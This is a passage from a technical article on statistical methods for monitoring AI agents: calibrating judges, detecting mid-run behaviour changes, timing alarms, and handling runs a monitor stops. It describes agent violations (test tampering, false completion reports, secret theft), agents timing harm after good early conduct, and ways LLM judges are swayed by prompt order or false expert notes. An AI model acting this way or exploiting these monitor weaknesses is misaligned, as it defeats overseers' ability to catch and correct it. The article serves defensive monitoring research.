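|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrategyQA (general knowledge) | 0.701 | 0.709 | −0.569 | −0.425 | −0.436 |
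| HotpotQA (looking up facts) | 0.556 | 0.544 | −2.642 | −0.677 | −0.679 |
| τ²-bench (customer service) | 0.623 | 0.611 | −6.351 | −0.679 | −0.687 |

On τ²-bench, the model mostly stated a confidence of 0.90, 0.95 or 1.00, but only 44% of its runs succeeded. The correction changed these values to 0.33, 0.34 and 0.47. It greatly improved TPS but barely changed AUROC.

That improvement is so large partly because the logarithmic score of a 1.00 forecast for a failed run is minus infinity, or −13.8 if the forecast is capped at 0.999999. The improvement is more modest under the Brier version of the score, which uses squared error. The average error on τ²-bench fell from 0.543 to 0.243, compared with 0.247 for the constant forecast. The corrected confidence was therefore calibrated but contained almost no information about which runs would succeed.

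Binned calibration error detected the model's overconfidence on τ²-bench, falling from 0.537 to 0.082, but it gave the constant forecast a perfect score of zero.

Raghu and colleagues fitted their correction to all steps together, so their results show that the model was overconfident overall, but not whether its confidence drifted between early and late steps. Calibrating each stage separately might have improved the scores further, but no one seems to have tested this on these runs.

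### Models that cling to their first belief

Estimates can also drift because a model becomes attached to its own first answer. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, tested for this with the regression

change in belief = β₀ + β₁ × earlier belief + error.

The Martingale Score is the slope, β₁, and it should be zero. A positive slope means that, relative to the average change, high beliefs tend to rise further and low ones to fall further. A negative slope means that early beliefs were too extreme and later moved back towards the middle.

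The researchers asked six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, to answer forecasting questions, judge contested opinions from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, and decide whether to accept scientific papers. GPT-4o then rated, from 0 to 1, the belief expressed at each step of the models' reasoning. The researchers used three different prompts, and the score was positive in 51 of the 54 combinations of model, prompt and subject.

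The average slope per reasoning step was 0.037 for forecasting, 0.103 for contested opinions and 0.086 for paper decisions. These slopes are small, but their effects can accumulate. With a slope of 0.1, beliefs of 0.5 and 0.7 move from 0.20 apart to 0.22 after one step and 0.32 after five. Telling the models to think critically barely lowered the average slope, which was 0.072 with that instruction and 0.075 with no special prompt. When two copies of a model debated the forecasting questions instead, none of the 18 scores differed significantly from zero.

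Random errors in GPT-4o's ratings can't explain the positive slopes. If a rating is too high by chance, the next one will probably be lower, which pushes the slope down.

A positive slope could still mean that the early beliefs were too timid, as with the scores of 0.5 and 0.7 in the calibration example. The best evidence that the models' early beliefs biased their later ones is that, on the forecasting questions, combinations with scores further from zero made less accurate forecasts. He and colleagues did not find this link for paper decisions, perhaps because acceptance is itself noisy. All six models are now old, and no new evidence arrived while they reasoned, so we don't know how large the effect would be in a current model monitoring an agent.

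The Martingale Score also doesn't detect drift that is the same in every run. If every estimate rises by 0.3 between step 10 and the end, the slope is zero, so a developer should check the average change as well as the slope.

### Judges that react to the order of the evidence

A monitor can also misjudge a run because of where the evidence appears in its prompt. Bounite and Iklassov (2026), in *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations*, asked seven language models to judge 98 actions that customer-service agents wanted to take. Each judge saw a policy, the conversation and the proposed action, and chose to allow the action, block it or ask the user. They then reordered the items in this evidence without changing their wording.

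Changing the order changed the decision for between 7% and 91% of the proposed actions, depending on the judge. Repeating the same order changed the decision for at most 4%, so random variation explains little of this.

The researchers then tried asking each judge about three random orders and accepting a decision only if all three answers agreed. To measure the gain, they evaluated each action twice, with different orders, and counted how often the two evaluations reached conflicting decisions:

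| Judge | Actions with different decisions across orders | Conflicts, one order | Conflicts, three must agree | No decision, three must agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 7% | 3% | 0% | 5% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 17% | 7% | 0% | 10% |
| K2-Horizon-375B | 26% | 8% | 0% | 11% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 65% | 26% | 1% | 38% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 89% | 47% | 1% | 65% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% | 39% | 1% | 57% |
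| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 91% | 39% | 2% | 57% |

The first column makes Gemini 3.8 Flash look slightly steadier than it is, because that model was tested on seven orders and most of the others on eleven. It was still the steadiest when the researchers compared all seven judges on the same seven orders.

Requiring agreement almost eliminates conflicts, but it triples the number of calls to the judge and leaves the weaker judges undecided on 38% to 65% of actions. For the three steadiest judges, accepting two matching answers out of three leaves conflicts on 2% to 5% of actions and no decision on at most 1%. Their mistakes could still be serious, because every changed decision switched between allowing an action and blocking it.

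These figures measure consistency rather than accuracy, because the 98 actions came without correct answers. A judge that makes the same mistake in every order would still get a perfect score.

A developer can't shuffle the steps of a run for a monitor, because a test before an edit means something different from a test after it. The developer can still shuffle items that have no natural order, such as separate policy documents or a list of available tools.

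### Verdicts that arrive before the evidence

Earlier verdicts in a judge's prompt can influence its decision more than the evidence does. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions*, gave models borderline requests alongside three similar past cases. Changing only the recorded decisions on those cases from "deny" to "approve" raised approval of the new request by roughly 30 to 55 percentage points.

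A false expert verdict can sway a judge even when the judge can check the facts. Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, gave four judges the full record of an agent's run and tools to inspect the files or database it had worked on. They added a one-sentence note claiming that a domain expert had already reviewed the run and reached a verdict. The claimed verdict was always the opposite of the one the judge gave without the note. Across five datasets, the false note overturned up to 40% of a judge's correct verdicts.

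In one case, an agent had to copy 200 customer records into a database. Without the note, the judge counted the records and passed the run with a confidence of 0.99. With the note, it counted the same 200 records and wrote that the evidence strongly indicated success, but then failed the run in deference to the expert. This was the usual pattern for the two Claude judges, which had investigated and reached the right conclusion before abandoning it in 67% (Claude Sonnet 4.6) and 75% (Claude Opus 4.7) of their harmful reversals.

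The note had about the same effect at the end of the prompt as in the opening instructions, and roughly half as much in the middle of the run's record, so its influence doesn't seem to depend on coming first. The judges seem to defer to a confident authority wherever it appears. On four of the five datasets, a false claim of failure did more damage than a false claim of success, so a monitor with the power to end runs might wrongly stop more of them.

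Adding a line that warned the judge not to rely on earlier reviews cut Sonnet 4.6's harmful reversals from 18% to 5%. It also reduced the benefit of correct notes. Without the line, they corrected the judge in 30% of the cases it would have gotten wrong on its own; with it, they did so in 12%.

A monitor that checks a run every few steps may see its own earlier verdicts. Brown and colleagues' results and the Martingale Score both suggest that an early verdict could influence the later ones, though Brown and colleagues did not test this. A developer can test for this influence by running the later checks with and without the earlier verdicts.

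### Telling the two faults apart

A monitor may misread evidence because of where it appears in the prompt, or it may fail to allow for evidence that hasn't arrived. Suppose one monitor gives a run 0.3 at step 10 regardless of the order of its prompt, although 60% of such runs succeed. Its estimate is too low because it counts missing evidence against the run before that evidence is due. Suppose another monitor gives the run 0.4, 0.6 or 0.8 depending on the order, and its estimates over all runs average 0.6 at every step. Its average doesn't drift, but its score for any one run depends partly on how the prompt was arranged.

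Comparing average scores between steps reveals only the first monitor's fault, and shuffling the prompt reveals only the second's. Calibrating by stage corrects the first monitor, but if the second's scores reflect only the order of the prompt, the most calibration can do is replace them all with 0.6. Averaging the second monitor's scores over several orders would remove much of the noise and keep any real information about the run.

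Calibration can remove some position effects. If the monitor's prompt always puts the policy first and the latest step last, and this order lowers every score by the same amount, calibration will correct the shift. But the correction only holds for that order, so a developer should finalize the prompt before calibrating and recalibrate after changing it.

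## What changes when a single harmful step decides the verdict?

A coding agent can recover from a wrong diagnosis, but it can't take back a password it has sent to a stranger. A judge can therefore fail the run as soon as it confirms one violation, but when the early steps are clean, a later step could still be harmful.

Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents*, give a formula for the risk. If every safety-critical action carries at least a chance ε of a violation, whatever happened before it, the chance of at least one violation in n such actions is at least

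1 − (1 − ε)^n.

When ε is 1%, the risk of a harmful step somewhere in 100 actions is at least 63%. If the first 50 actions are harmless, the risk of one in the remaining 50 is still at least 39%.

The risk per action can also grow during a run. In one test scenario, a user tells an agent to get approval before deleting any email, and much later asks it to clean the inbox again. Across 103 scenarios, GPT-5.5 finished the task but broke the rule in 12.4% of attempts when the rule appeared only far back in a long history, compared with 1.0% when the new request repeated the rule. An agent that obeys a rule just after receiving it may therefore still break it a hundred steps later.

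It also matters which step counts as the violation. *MobileGrail* (2026) describes an agent making a payment on a phone. The agent selects the wrong recipient at step 6, enters the amount at step 7 and taps "Send" at step 8, which only opens a confirmation box. The money moves at step 9, when the agent taps "Confirm". Only step 9 is a violation, since the agent could have cancelled the payment before then.

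Someone also has to check the flagged step after an alarm, because the alarm may be false. Suppose 80 of 1,000 runs contain a violation, and a monitor flags 90% of those runs and 5% of the clean ones. It raises 72 correct alarms and 46 false ones.

### Detecting a change partway through

A monitor often gets only weak signals that an agent has started to misbehave. Wald's test, described earlier, compares a run that is bad throughout with one that is good throughout, so it doesn't fit an agent that works properly for 100 steps and then goes wrong. Change detection instead tests whether the behaviour changed at some unknown step.

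The best-known method is CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954. It updates a score W after every step:

W_t = max(0, W_{t−1} + ℓ_t),

where ℓ_t is the log likelihood ratio,

ℓ_t = ln [P(evidence at step t | after the change) / P(evidence at step t | before it)].

The monitor raises an alarm when W reaches a threshold. Suppose it labels each step "suspicious" or "fine", and suspicious labels make up 20% of the total before the change and 80% after it. A suspicious label then adds ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39, and a fine label subtracts the same amount. In this invented run, the agent's behaviour changes after step 5 and the threshold is 4.16, or three suspicious labels in a row starting from zero:

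| Step | Label | Running sum | CUSUM (W) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fine | −1.39 | 0 |
| 2 | Fine | −2.77 | 0 |
| 3 | Suspicious | −1.39 | 1.39 |
| 4 | Fine | −2.77 | 0 |
| 5 | Fine | −4.16 | 0 |
| 6 | Suspicious | −2.77 | 1.39 |
| 7 | Suspicious | −1.39 | 2.77 |
| 8 | Suspicious | 0 | 4.16 (alarm) |

The running sum is the logarithm of the ratio in Wald's test. At step 8 it is back at zero, because the early good steps have cancelled out the recent bad ones. A longer good record delays detection much more. After 100 normal steps, the running sum averages about −83, and it would need about 105 bad steps to reach the threshold. CUSUM needs four or five, because W never falls below zero, so a long good record can't offset later bad steps.

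### Delay against false alarms

A higher threshold produces fewer false alarms but a longer delay. In this example both can be calculated exactly:

| Threshold, in suspicious labels | Average steps to a false alarm | Average steps to detect a change |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30 | 2.8 |
| 3 | 135 | 4.5 |
| 4 | 560 | 6.1 |
| 5 | 2,265 | 7.8 |

The delays assume the worst case, in which W is at zero when the change comes. Raising the threshold by one label adds less than two steps of delay but makes false alarms at least four times rarer.

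Statisticians call the average time to a false alarm the average run length. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) applies the method to false statements in a model's output, with the usual goal of minimising the delay while keeping the average run length above a chosen minimum. CUSUM has the shortest worst-case average delay of any method with the same average run length, provided the probabilities before and after the change are known.

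For real agents they rarely are. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, extended the method to cases where they are not. In the betting picture from earlier, a single gambler started with one unit of money. Now a new gambler arrives at every step with one unit and bets that the change has just happened. Their combined money is

M_t = L_t × (M_{t−1} + 1),

where L_t can be any multiplier that averages at most 1 while behaviour is normal. Without a change, the gamblers hold on average no more than they brought, which is t units after t steps. An e-detector is any running measure of evidence that obeys this limit at every stopping time. If the alarm goes off when M reaches b, the gamblers must on average have brought at least b units by then, so the average run length is at least b. This holds even if an adversary picks the moment of the change.

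A monitor can have a long average run length and still raise many early false alarms. One that raises an alarm at step 1 in half of all clean runs, and at step 2,000 in the rest, has an average run length of about 1,000. Ramdas (2026), in *Universality of e-detectors for ARL control*, proves that this can't happen with e-detectors, because their chance of a false alarm by step t is at most t/b. To keep that chance within 5% over a 60-step run, b must be at least 1,200.

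The bound can be quite loose. In the label example, a threshold of four labels corresponds to b = 4⁴ = 256, which guarantees a false-alarm rate of at most 23% over 60 steps, while the true rate is about 10%.

Agents also change their behaviour for good reasons. A detector trained on the reading phase may raise an alarm whenever an agent starts to edit, so the developer still needs to know what is normal at each stage.

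### Too few steps to notice

Change detection needs several steps after the change, and many runs don't have that many. Dubey (2026), in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, built CUSUM monitors and tested them on 2,823 agent runs, many with deliberately inserted faults. When at least nine steps remained after the fault began, the main monitor's detection rate was 40 percentage points higher than that of a simpler monitor with no memory of earlier steps. With three steps or fewer, the advantage was nine points.

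In a public collection of runs from other projects, 61% of failures ended within three steps of the fault. The monitor ranked these runs fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.745. But at a threshold meant to allow 5% false alarms, it caught only 4.8% of failures, about as many as random flagging would. The monitor also depended heavily on calibration, and after Dubey calibrated it on one small model, it flagged 75% of another model's healthy runs.

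*Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) reports a similar problem with recorded sequences of four tasks each. Of 48 sequences, 17 ended before the monitor raised an alarm. The paper concludes that short deployments also need checks on the agent's actions and limits on what it can access.

In the phone payment example, a monitor that responds even one step late can't prevent the harm. It has to judge the tap on "Confirm" before the phone carries it out.

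### StepShield and the timing of alarms

Most safety benchmarks record whether a monitor flagged a harmful run, but not whether it did so before the damage. *StepShield* (Felicia, Eniolade and colleagues, 2026) was designed to measure timing as well. The first version, from January 2026, contains 9,213 coding runs. Of these, 1,278 are in pairs, each with a rogue run and a clean run on the same task. The other 7,935 form a test set in which 8.1% of runs are rogue. The violations include deleting files without permission, stealing secrets, tampering with tests and falsely reporting that a task is complete.

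Annotators marked the first step that a reasonable observer would call a clear violation. They treated ambiguous steps as harmless, and if a later step made the violation clear, they marked that step. Two annotators agreed well on a sample of 500 runs, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.82.

The benchmark has three measures of timing:

- The early intervention rate is the share of rogue runs that the monitor flags at or before the first violation.
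- The intervention gap is the average number of steps from the violation to the alarm, counting an early alarm as zero.
- Tokens saved is the share of the run's tokens that stopping at the alarm would avoid.

Felicia and colleagues compared a pattern matcher that looks for telltale commands, a checker of explicit rules, a language model (GPT-4.1-mini) that judges every step, and a hybrid that calls the model only when the cheaper checks are unsure:

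| Monitor | Accuracy | Early intervention rate | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern matcher | 56% | 26% | 16.7% |
| Rule checker | 50% | 18% | 10.9% |
| Language model | 63% | 59% | 35.8% |
| Hybrid | 66% | 41% | 24.9% |

The language model is only seven points more accurate than the pattern matcher, but it intervenes early more than twice as often. The hybrid is the most accurate but intervenes early much less often than the language model. A developer who chose by accuracy would pick the hybrid and get later alarms.

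### Do real violations fall where StepShield puts them?

According to the revised paper, a language model wrote each run from a prompt that set its length, with every length from 3 to 20 steps equally likely. For a rogue run, the prompt also named the violation and the step where it should begin, which was equally likely to be any step except the first and last.

StepShield takes its kinds of violation, but not their timing, from 127 patterns based on incidents the researchers had seen or found in security databases. A real agent can tamper with a test only once it has found one, and it has little reason to do so before its own fix fails. The matplotlib agent made its first edit at step 23 of 57, by which point every StepShield run would have ended. StepShield also spreads violations evenly, so about half of them begin by the halfway point. A clean first half is therefore more reassuring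 in StepShield than it would be for an agent whose breaches come late.

Felicia and colleagues' breakdown suggests that this affects the scores. The language model's early intervention rate was 68% for violations in the first quarter of a run and 49% for those in the last quarter. It was 71% in runs of up to eight steps and 47% in runs of 15 or more. If real runs are longer and their violations come later, the monitor will probably do worse than its average of 59%.

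Nobody seems to have published the distribution of when violations occur during ordinary use. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey, recommends that evaluators report the steps at which violations occur and how many steps pass before the first one. Benchmark designers could then copy the real timing.

### Rewarding alarms that come too soon

A monitor that raises an alarm at the first step of every run would get a perfect early intervention rate and an intervention gap of zero on StepShield, and it would save most of the tokens. But its accuracy on the test set would be 8.1%, because it would also flag every clean run.

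The language model's score probably includes some lucky guesses of this kind, because the model flagged 36% of the clean runs in the pairs. If its false alarms are spread evenly over the steps, it would also raise a false alarm before the violation in roughly a fifth of rogue runs, and the original measure would count each of these as a success.

The revised paper counts an alarm as on time only if it comes between the start of the violation and three steps later. A monitor's score is the share of the rogue runs it detected in which the alarm was on time. On 216 new runs, the language model scored 89% and the pattern matcher 23%. Random timing would have scored 24%, so the pattern matcher's alarms were no better timed than chance. The pattern matcher also flagged 78% of clean runs.

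The revision also reports the same early intervention rates on the original pairs, 59% and 26%, even though the definition has changed. That makes it unclear what the original gap measured. The new rule also has a weakness, because it gives no credit for a justified warning one step before a database is deleted but full credit for an alarm three steps afterwards.

Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *StepSafe*, define a correct early alarm by marking three points in each harmful run:

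- The signal is the first step at which the risk is visible in the record.
- The boundary is the step that breaks the rule.
- The last preventable step is the latest at which stepping in still averts the harm.

An alarm is correct if it comes at any point from the signal through the last step at which the violation can be prevented. In the phone payment, the signal comes at step 6, when the agent chooses the wrong recipient. The violation occurs at step 9, which is also the last step at which it can be prevented. An alarm at step 3 is a false alarm, even though a violation follows, because nothing in the record justifies it at that point. At step 7 the monitor should ask the user, and at step 9 it should block the action.

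Gu and colleagues trained their monitor with this schedule, penalising any intervention before the signal. They then compared monitors on harmful runs not stopped in time and on safe runs flagged by mistake:

| Monitor | Harmful runs not stopped in time | Safe runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| ShieldAgent | 4.7% | 65.3% |
| AgentDoG | 8.2% | 58.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18.0% | 17.5% |
| StepSafe-8B | 21.7% | 25.2% |
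| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22.2% | 11.5% |

ShieldAgent and AgentDoG prevent the most harm, but only by flagging most safe runs as well.

Another test used 327 pairs of runs, each with a harmful run and a safe run on the same task. A monitor that responds only to how risky the task is would flag both. The smaller StepSafe model judged both runs correctly in 75.5% of pairs and flagged both in 16.5%. This is good evidence that it responds to what the agent does, although it could raise an alarm at any step of each run.

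The positions of the three points are uncertain because a language model marked them after reading the finished run and another model checked them. Models did badly at locating the first mistake in coding runs, and the first visible sign of a risk may be just as hard to agree on. The last preventable step should be easier, since it usually involves a concrete action such as a payment or a deletion.

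Early steps sometimes contain little evidence of harm. *JANUS* (2026) tested a guard on partial and complete runs. On average over three benchmarks, harm got through in 28% of cases when the guard saw only the first quarter of the run, and in 7% when it saw the whole run. Under a scoring rule that requires an alarm in the first quarter, the guard would often have to guess.

### When the agent can influence the order

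So far, the nature of the work has determined the order of the evidence. But an agent may also be able to choose when to do something harmful, and may have a reason to behave well first. An arrival curve fitted to past runs is then unreliable, because it describes when violations happened under earlier conditions. If the agent's timing depends on how people monitor it, the curve can change as soon as they start to rely on the curve.

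Good early conduct also becomes weaker evidence. Sobel (1985), in *A Theory of Credibility*, modelled someone who must decide whether to trust a person with unknown motives. Reliable behaviour builds a reputation, and the person can sometimes gain by exploiting it. An untrustworthy person may therefore behave just as reliably as a trustworthy one for a while.

By Bayes' theorem, clean early steps lower the risk only to the extent that an untrustworthy agent is less likely than a trustworthy one to produce them. In the earlier example, where 10% of runs contain a breach, a clean first half lowered the risk to 5.3% if half of the breaches showed by then. If every untrustworthy agent waits until the second half to commit its breach, the risk stays at 10% after a clean first half.

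CUSUM is less exposed to this than a running sum, because good behaviour can't build up in its score to offset later harm. The e-detector's limit on false alarms also holds when the agent chooses when to change its behaviour. But limiting false alarms doesn't ensure that the monitor catches a violation in time.

In *Should the Timing of Inspections be Predictable?*, Ball and Knoepfle model an employer who hires someone for a long project and can make costly checks on whether they are working. The worker can respond to how the checks are timed. Predictable checks are best if the work mainly produces breakthroughs, and random checks are best if it mainly prevents breakdowns. Avoiding a forbidden step is closer to preventing a breakdown, so random checks would be better under this model.

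Inspections of American nursing homes are usually unannounced but tend to follow a regular schedule. Gandhi, Olenski and Shi found in *Predictably Unpredictable Inspections* that homes reduced their effort after an inspection and increased it as the next one approached. Patient survival followed the same pattern. It is unclear whether AI agents respond to inspections similarly, since nursing homes have owners who save money by cutting staff.

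Random checks can also miss the one step that causes the harm. If a reviewer checks each step with a probability of 10%, an agent that commits 20 violations has an 88% chance of being caught at least once, but an agent that commits only one has a 10% chance, wherever in the run it comes. Random checks can therefore expose or discourage repeated misconduct, but every irreversible action needs a check before it takes effect.

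## What is lost when stopped runs never show their outcome?

When a monitor stops a run, no one learns how the run would have turned out. Statisticians call such a run censored. A fixed step limit censors every run that reaches it, however well the agent is doing, whereas a monitor censors the runs that look bad.

In the matplotlib study, a run that reached the 100-step limit without a solution had failed. The limit hides its outcome only if the question is whether the agent would have succeeded with more steps.

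### Two assumptions about stopping

Raghu and colleagues state two assumptions that allow an evaluator to score censored runs fairly:

1. For a given task, the step at which the limit falls is independent of the step at which the outcome would have been settled.
2. Given the record up to the stop, the fact that the run stopped there says nothing more about whether it would have succeeded.

A 30-step limit set in advance meets the first assumption because it is the same for every run. A monitor violates that assumption because it stops each run at a point that depends on how the work is going.

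Standard corrections use the runs that continue to estimate how the stopped runs would have gone. This works if a server failure ends a random third of the runs at step 20, because the lost runs would probably have gone much like the rest. But if a monitor stops the worst-looking third, the remaining runs are better than the ones it stopped.

The second assumption can hold if the monitor reads only the saved record, but it fails if the monitor also uses something the record leaves out, such as the model's internal activations. Even when the assumption holds, a monitor with a fixed threshold stops every run whose record looks bad enough, so there are no finished runs with similar records to learn from.

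Raghu and colleagues applied these assumptions to 500 attempts at WebShop, a simulated online shop. The agent finished 163 runs and reached the 30-step limit in 145. The other 192 ended because the agent produced malformed output, and the researchers excluded them because malformed output is a sign of trouble. The finished runs averaged 9.9 steps, so scoring them alone would leave out the longest and probably hardest attempts.

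### Scoring an unfinished run

To score forecasts on a stopped run, Raghu and colleagues replace the unknown outcome with its probability. If q_Z is the chance that the run would have succeeded from the point where it stopped, a forecast F made at any earlier step gets a logarithmic score of

q_Z ln F + (1 − q_Z) ln(1 − F).

As with finished runs, the total is a weighted sum over the steps. When nobody has estimated q_Z, a simpler version sets it to zero, which counts every stopped run as a failure. If the true q_Z is 0.3, the two versions reward different forecasts:

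| Forecast | Score with q_Z = 0.3 | Score if the stop counts as a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.76 | −0.11 |
| 0.3 | −0.61 | −0.36 |
| 0.5 | −0.69 | −0.69 |

The first version favours the honest forecast of 0.3, and the second favours the lowest forecast available. In general, the simpler score rewards a monitor for reporting the chance that a run will both finish and succeed. That is lower than q_t by

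P(the run is stopped and would have succeeded | h_t).

The researchers restarted 100 HotpotQA runs that had reached a seven-step limit, up to ten times each. Among the 87 runs with enough usable results, the average success rate was 24%. About two-thirds of these runs never succeeded, but 23% succeeded in more than half of their restarts.

Counting all these runs as failures improved the average score of the agent's calibrated confidence from −0.574 to −0.469, but worsened the score of its original, overconfident statements from −1.287 to −1.925. An evaluator who does this will therefore tend to prefer pessimistic monitors.

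### What the monitor's log leaves out

Suppose a monitor stops 30 of 100 runs, nine of which would have succeeded. Of the 70 runs it lets through, 56 succeed and 14 fail. The developer has only the log, and can either count the stopped runs as failures or leave them out:

| | Truth | Stops counted as failures | Stops left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's success rate without the monitor | 65% | 56% | 80% |
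| Stops that were correct | 21 of 30 | 30 of 30 | Unknown |
| Successful runs stopped | 9 of 65 | 0 of 56 | Unknown |
| Failing runs stopped | 21 of 35 | 30 of 44 | Unknown |

If every stopped run is counted as a failure, the monitor appears to have made no false stops, even if all 30 stopped runs would have succeeded.

Retraining on this log can make the monitor worse. Suppose the monitor counts warning signs, such as repeated errors, and stops any run whose chance of success is below 35%:

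| Warning signs | Runs | Would succeed | Successes in the log |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 44 | 44 |
| One | 20 | 12 | 12 |
| Two or more | 30 | 9 | 0, because all were stopped |

The developer now trains a simpler monitor that detects only whether a run has had any warning. Of the 50 runs with a warning, 21 (42%) would succeed if allowed to finish, so the new monitor should stop none of them. But the log shows only 12 successes (24%), so the monitor stops all 50 runs and loses 21 successes instead of nine. All 50 stops then look correct in the next log.

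Leaving out the stopped runs causes the opposite mistake. The log then shows that 12 of 20 runs with a warning succeeded, or 60%, so warnings look less serious than they are. This error at least corrects itself, because the new monitor lets such runs finish and the next log shows the true rate of 42%.

Liang and colleagues avoided this problem when they first trained StopLoss by using only completed runs. They labelled every excerpt from a failed run as a reason to abort. Once such a monitor is in use, it stops runs before their outcomes are known, and its developers would need those outcomes to retrain it the same way.

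### Bail decisions and loans

A judge who keeps a defendant in jail before trial never finds out whether that person would have returned to court, and a bank doesn't learn whether a rejected applicant would have repaid the loan. *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017) describes such data as selectively labelled, because earlier decisions determine which outcomes anyone observes.

A model trained on released defendants learns how risky defendants are among those a judge considered safe enough to release. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out that this is different from learning how risky defendants are in general. Similarly, a monitor retrained on finished runs learns about runs that an earlier monitor allowed to continue.

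Comparing lenient and strict judges can recover some of the missing information. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) uses data on 758,027 defendants in New York City, where the judge on a case depends largely on who is working that day. Lenient and strict judges therefore see similar defendants, and the lenient judges' records show what happens when people whom a strict judge would have jailed are released.

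Stricter judges jailed 13.0 percentage points more of their defendants than the most lenient fifth of judges did, and reduced missed court appearances by 18.7%. Kleinberg and colleagues calculated that jailing defendants in order of predicted risk would have achieved the same reduction by jailing only 6.3 points more. The calculation only adds people to those the lenient judges jailed, so it requires outcomes only for defendants who were released.

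A developer could copy this by assigning each run at random to a lenient or a strict threshold. Suppose the lenient one stops 10 runs in every 100 and the strict one stops those 10 and 20 more. Under the lenient threshold, the 20 extra runs finish. If eight of them succeed, the strict threshold makes at least eight false stops per 100 runs. How the 10 runs stopped by both thresholds would have ended is still unknown.

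Researchers can also fill in missing outcomes from similar cases, but the judge may have noticed something that isn't in the file. *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (2026) warns that every method of filling in such labels depends on assumptions nobody can verify. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) describes one method that assumes a bad outcome whenever several decision-makers consistently reject a case. This would be risky with AI monitors because they may make the same mistakes, as the near-identical answers of the two GPT-6 judges suggested.

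### Letting some flagged runs continue

Many flagged agent runs do no harm beyond wasting computing time, so a developer can let a random share of them continue to see how they end. A court can't release dangerous defendants at random for the same purpose.

Suppose the monitor from the earlier example flags 300 of 1,000 runs, and each flagged run has a 10% chance of continuing. On average 30 continue, and nine of those succeed. Each stands for ten flagged runs, so it gets a weight of 1/0.1 = 10:

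| | Runs | Outcomes seen | Successes seen | Weight | Estimated successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not flagged | 700 | 700 | 560 | 1 | 560 |
| Flagged | 300 | 30 | 9 | 10 | 90 |

The estimated success rate is 650/1,000, or 65%, which is right. Statisticians call this inverse-probability weighting. If p_i is the chance that run i is allowed to finish, and R_i is 1 if it does finish and 0 otherwise, then

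estimated success rate = (1/n) × Σ R_i Y_i / p_i.

The estimate is unbiased because R_i equals p_i on average, so R_i/p_i averages 1.

The disadvantage is that chance affects the estimate more. The number of successes among the continued runs usually varies by about three, and each one changes the estimate by ten, so the estimated total is typically off by about 28 successes. The share of stops that were mistakes is even less certain. Seeing only a tenth of the outcomes makes its variance ten times as large, so nine successes in 30 runs give a 95% interval of 15% to 49%, compared with roughly 25% to 35% if all 300 flagged runs had finished.

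In a batch of 100 runs with nine potential false stops, there is a 39% chance (0.9^9) that none of the nine continues. The log would then show no mistakes. A developer with small batches should therefore combine several batches or let a larger share of runs continue.

A prediction can reduce the variance. If a model gives every flagged run a 30% chance of success, the developer can start with its estimate of 90 successes and use the continued runs only to correct it. This lowers the typical error from 28 successes to 24, and a model that can distinguish flagged runs likely to succeed from those likely to fail would lower it further. For runs that a monitor has stopped, Raghu and colleagues recommend either weighting or this combined approach, called doubly robust estimation.

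The random draw should happen only once per run. If a monitor flags a run at five checks and makes a new draw each time, with a 10% chance of letting the run continue, the run has a one in 100,000 chance of getting through all five. If it did and then succeeded, that one success would be weighted as 100,000 runs. The developer also has to record the probability used, because the weight depends on it.

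The best share of flagged runs to continue may fall over time. *Decision-Making Under Selective Labels* studies a decision-maker who learns a case's outcome only by accepting it. In the simplest version of the problem, it is best to accept cases freely at first and become stricter as outcomes accumulate. A developer might continue 30% of flagged runs at first, reduce that to 5% later, and raise it again when the agent changes.

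The share can't fall to zero, though, because no weighting could then make up for the missing outcomes, just as none can for a phase of a run that nobody samples. The log would be the same whether none of the 300 flagged runs would have succeeded or all of them, so the agent's true success rate could be anywhere from 56% to 86%. Collecting a million more runs under the same rule would not narrow this range, so any single estimate within it depends on an assumption.

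### When a run can't safely continue

If letting a flagged run continue would be unsafe or too slow, the developer can save its state and restart a copy later in an isolated environment. Raghu and colleagues suggest restarting all the stopped runs if this is cheap. Otherwise, the developer can restart some of them and train a model on the results to predict how the rest would have ended. This model must be separate from the monitor under evaluation, or the monitor's own forecasts could influence its score.

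Restarting many stopped runs once each gives a better estimate of the average success rate than restarting a few many times. About two-thirds of the HotpotQA runs never succeeded when restarted from where they stopped, so restarting the same run repeatedly mostly gave the same result.

Restarting a stopped run doesn't always work. Some of the coding runs in the matplotlib study couldn't be replayed exactly, and it would be harder to restore a conversation with a real customer or a website that has since changed.

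Some runs have to stop and can't be copied safely either. Suppose five of the 30 flagged runs in the first example were about to send money to a stranger, and the other 25 were only struggling. The developer lets a random share of the 25 continue and estimates from these that eight of the 25 would have succeeded. The agent's overall success rate is then between 64% and 69%, apart from sampling error, because between none and all five of the dangerous runs could have succeeded. The width of this range always equals the share of runs whose outcomes nobody can observe or estimate, so the missing outcomes matter little if a monitor stops few runs for safety.

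A reviewer can often tell from the record whether the payment in each of those five runs really was a violation, without letting it go through. That is more useful to know than whether the agent would have finished its task, which the developer may not care about.

### Runs cut short during training

Developers also cut runs short while training a model by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and learns from rewards. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements showing that generating the attempts takes about 70% to over 90% of the time for each training step when the update has to wait for them to finish.

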